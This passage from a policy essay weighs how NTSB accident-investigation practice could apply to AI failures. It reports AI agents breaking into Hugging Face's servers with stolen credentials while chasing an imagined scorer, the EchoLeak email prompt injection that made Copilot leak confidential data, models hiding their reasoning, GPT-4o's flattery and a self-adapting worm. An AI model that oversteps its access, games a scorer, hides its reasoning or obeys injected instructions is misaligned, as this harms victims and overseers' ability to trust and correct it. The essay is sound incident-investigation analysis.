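Several teams investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with no overall leader, so nobody could order one team to give its evidence to another or decide that the training history needed examining after OpenAI left it out.

An investigator-in-charge could do both, and would still be there a year later to explain why the team had dropped a theory. The job suits AI failures as it is, because it mainly involves coordinating specialists who know their subjects better than the investigator does. Someone who has run complicated investigations might do it better than a leading AI researcher.

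Some of an NTSB investigator-in-charge's powers, such as deciding who may take apart a fuel pump, need to be adapted for AI failures. The equivalent is deciding when a developer may retrain the model, delete a test environment or overwrite a faulty configuration. Developers should be able to make emergency fixes without permission, just as rescue work goes ahead at a crash, but they should have to copy the original state first.

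### Company experts as parties: usable with changes

An AI investigation needs the developer's engineers, as the EchoLeak case shows. In 2025, researchers discovered that an attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but according to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories left out the sensitive details that would explain how and why the assistant complied. To find the cause and check the repair, outsiders would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

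The NTSB's rules for parties would work for AI failures because they let investigators use a company's experts to establish the facts but keep those experts out of the analysis. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such separation.

Unlike in NTSB investigations, the victim of an AI failure should normally be a party to the investigation. Aircraft passengers rarely have technical evidence to contribute, but Hugging Face's security team had begun to reconstruct the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. A victim's logs are also valuable because the agent didn't write them. The TechRadar piece advises companies to keep such records where agents can't reach them and to check an agent's account of its own actions.

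The board's staff would also have to choose the evidence themselves. OpenAI picked the transcripts for the first two visits by METR and Redwood. In an NTSB investigation, a company doesn't decide which wreckage the investigators see. An AI board would need the right to search the developer's systems, or at least to write the search and watch an engineer run it.

### Control of public statements: usable with changes

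The NTSB requires parties to an investigation to get approval before making public statements. This works when only a few companies operate the faulty part and regulators can reach them all. A faulty AI agent may have thousands of users the developer does not know, and attackers may already know about the weakness. Making the developer wait for an investigator's approval before warning users could cause harm.

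The last of the federal practices is that organisations should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Copying the NTSB's gag would work against this.

A better rule would let developers issue warnings and repair instructions at any time, with a copy to the investigator-in-charge, but bar them from commenting on the cause. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for that ban, because it took five weeks for the outside researchers to contradict part of OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked. OpenAI may have believed its account, but a developer's first explanation gets most of the publicity, and fewer people read the later correction.

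A board that bars a company from speaking publicly about an investigation has to inform the public itself. The NTSB does so through daily briefings and a preliminary report within weeks. An AI board that said nothing for a year would soon be unable to justify the restriction. Tesla objected to the NTSB's rule on similar grounds in 2018.

### Handover to criminal investigators: unsuitable

The FBI takes priority over the NTSB when there are signs of an intentional crime. This rarely happens, because few accidents look like sabotage. Many failures of AI agents, though, immediately look like crimes. The Hugging Face incident involved stolen credentials and a break-in to a company's servers, and it became clear only later that no human had ordered the attack. If AI investigations followed the same rule, the FBI would probably lead at the start of most serious cases, when the evidence is freshest.

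The federal definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. But investigators often have to find out whether anyone directed the agent, so the board can't use the answer to decide who should investigate.

The priority rule exists partly because two teams can't take possession of the same piece of wreckage. It matters much less in AI investigations, where each team can have an exact copy of a log. The safety investigators and the FBI could work in parallel from the first day, each with verified copies of the evidence, and the Attorney General would have to give written reasons for delaying an interview or a publication. Investigating an attack by a foreign government would require more secrecy, and the board would sometimes have to hold back a report.

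A parallel FBI investigation would make some witnesses more cautious. An engineer who knows about it may say less to anyone. The NTSB already faces this problem, since careless work that kills people can lead to a prosecution while its own investigation continues.

### Six differences between a crashed aircraft and a failed AI agent

Each of these practices developed around physical machines, and AI systems differ from those machines in six ways that could undermine the comparison.

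**AI failures often have no scene to travel to.** The NTSB handles many aviation cases remotely, and it had no wreckage to examine when it began investigating Waymo's robotaxis. For a serious AI failure, investigators would still travel, but more often to the developer's offices, much as aviation investigators visit the manufacturer's factory. The METR and Redwood researchers had to go to OpenAI's offices three times, and they identified the agents' main organiser only on the third visit. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up programmes for investigators to examine models on site.

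**The developer holds the evidence and can change it.** This is the most serious of the six. Addressing it requires several partial protections, starting with a legal duty to preserve evidence, like the one aircraft operators have. GovAI wants governments to specify exactly what developers must keep. The federal practices call for logs that are hard to tamper with, and copies held by the victim, the cloud company or an outside custodian would make changes easier to detect.

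Routine deletion may be a bigger threat to evidence than tampering. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the company to keep nothing unless the law required it. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days because it was reviewing records of its own tests. If the agent had been working for a customer on the default terms, and nothing had flagged its behaviour, Anthropic would have deleted the record 42 days before it found the tip.

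Preservation rules for developers also can't help when someone downloads an openly released model and runs it on their own computer, with no developer involved. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Matias and Zhang argue that these systems urgently need independent incident reporting. If one failed, the only logs might be on the victims' machines, and an investigation modelled on the NTSB's would be missing its most important party.

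**One fault can appear in many places at once.** The same aircraft design flies in many places, and the NTSB has learned to look beyond a single event. It covered two BlueCruise crashes in one report, and it can issue urgent recommendations before it knows the full cause. The problem is larger with AI because a developer can update a model for all its customers in a day. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved question whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many.

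It makes practical sense for investigators to open one case for each fault and add events to it as they come in, much as the NTSB added a March incident to its Waymo case. Similarly, financial resilience rules already require banks to group incidents to find common root causes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. For statistics, it would be better to count every event separately, because otherwise a fault that affected 10,000 people would look the same as one that affected two.

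**A saved model can be rerun.** This gives AI investigators an advantage over aircraft investigators, who can't fly a wrecked aircraft again. But participants at NIST's workshop pointed out that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, so a rerun may not reproduce the failure. The websites the agent visited will also have changed. At Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents were reacting to each other's messages, and a rerun would have to recreate all of that safely.

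Investigators should rerun the model many times and report how often the failure appears. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reruns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the rate in the UK institute's tests, 10 in 122, investigators would need 36 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it happened once in a thousand runs, they would need about 3,000. A failure that doesn't reappear in 20 reruns may still be real.

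Reruns are most useful when investigators change one thing at a time. Many of the agents at Hugging Face wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Investigators could rerun the test and tell the agents that no such scorer exists. If the attacks became much rarer, that would be strong evidence for the researchers' explanation. Volvo's simulations after the Tempe crash tested a safeguard in much the same way.

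All of this requires the original model, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the one behind most of the attack. The federal practices call for developers to preserve a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and its test environments, to the extent an investigation needs them. A board would need this preservation to be mandatory, and it would need a secure place to run the model.

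**The cause may be learned behaviour that even the developer can't explain.** In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. A model's written reasoning can help investigators, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Training can make it even less reliable, because models penalised for bad reasoning may learn to hide it.

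The NTSB faced a similar problem in Tempe and still produced a useful report, because it could show that the safeguards around the software were too weak. An AI board could likewise establish what the agent had access to, who was monitoring it and which safeguard failed. It could also write "undetermined" when it can't establish a cause, as the NTSB did after Steve Barnes's crash.

That reply is weaker for agents than it was for Uber's SUV. Barriers matter less when an agent needs broad access to do its job, because much of the protection then depends on the model's own judgement. If that judgement fails for unknown reasons, recommending more supervision may not prevent the next failure. The board would then have to recommend research or advise against using the model for that kind of work.

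**There are few AI developers to supply neutral experts.** Companies in an NTSB investigation aren't neutral either, but an airline and an engine maker check each other's claims because they have opposing interests, and an NTSB specialist runs the group. This is harder to arrange when one company built the model, designed the test and ran the agents. A rival developer could understand the evidence, but few companies would want to show a competitor how they train their models.

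The NTSB has worked without that balance, for example in the three-person software group in Tempe. But it rarely admits outside consultants, and an AI board would have to relax that rule. It could draw on non-profits such as METR and Redwood, universities, security firms and, for particular tests, the government institutes.

Even this pool is small, and its members keep changing employers. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Another contributor now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. None of these moves is improper, but a board would need strict rules on financial interests and recent employment, and some of the best-qualified people would not meet them. So the board would have to train some of its own investigators from the start, as the NTSB does.
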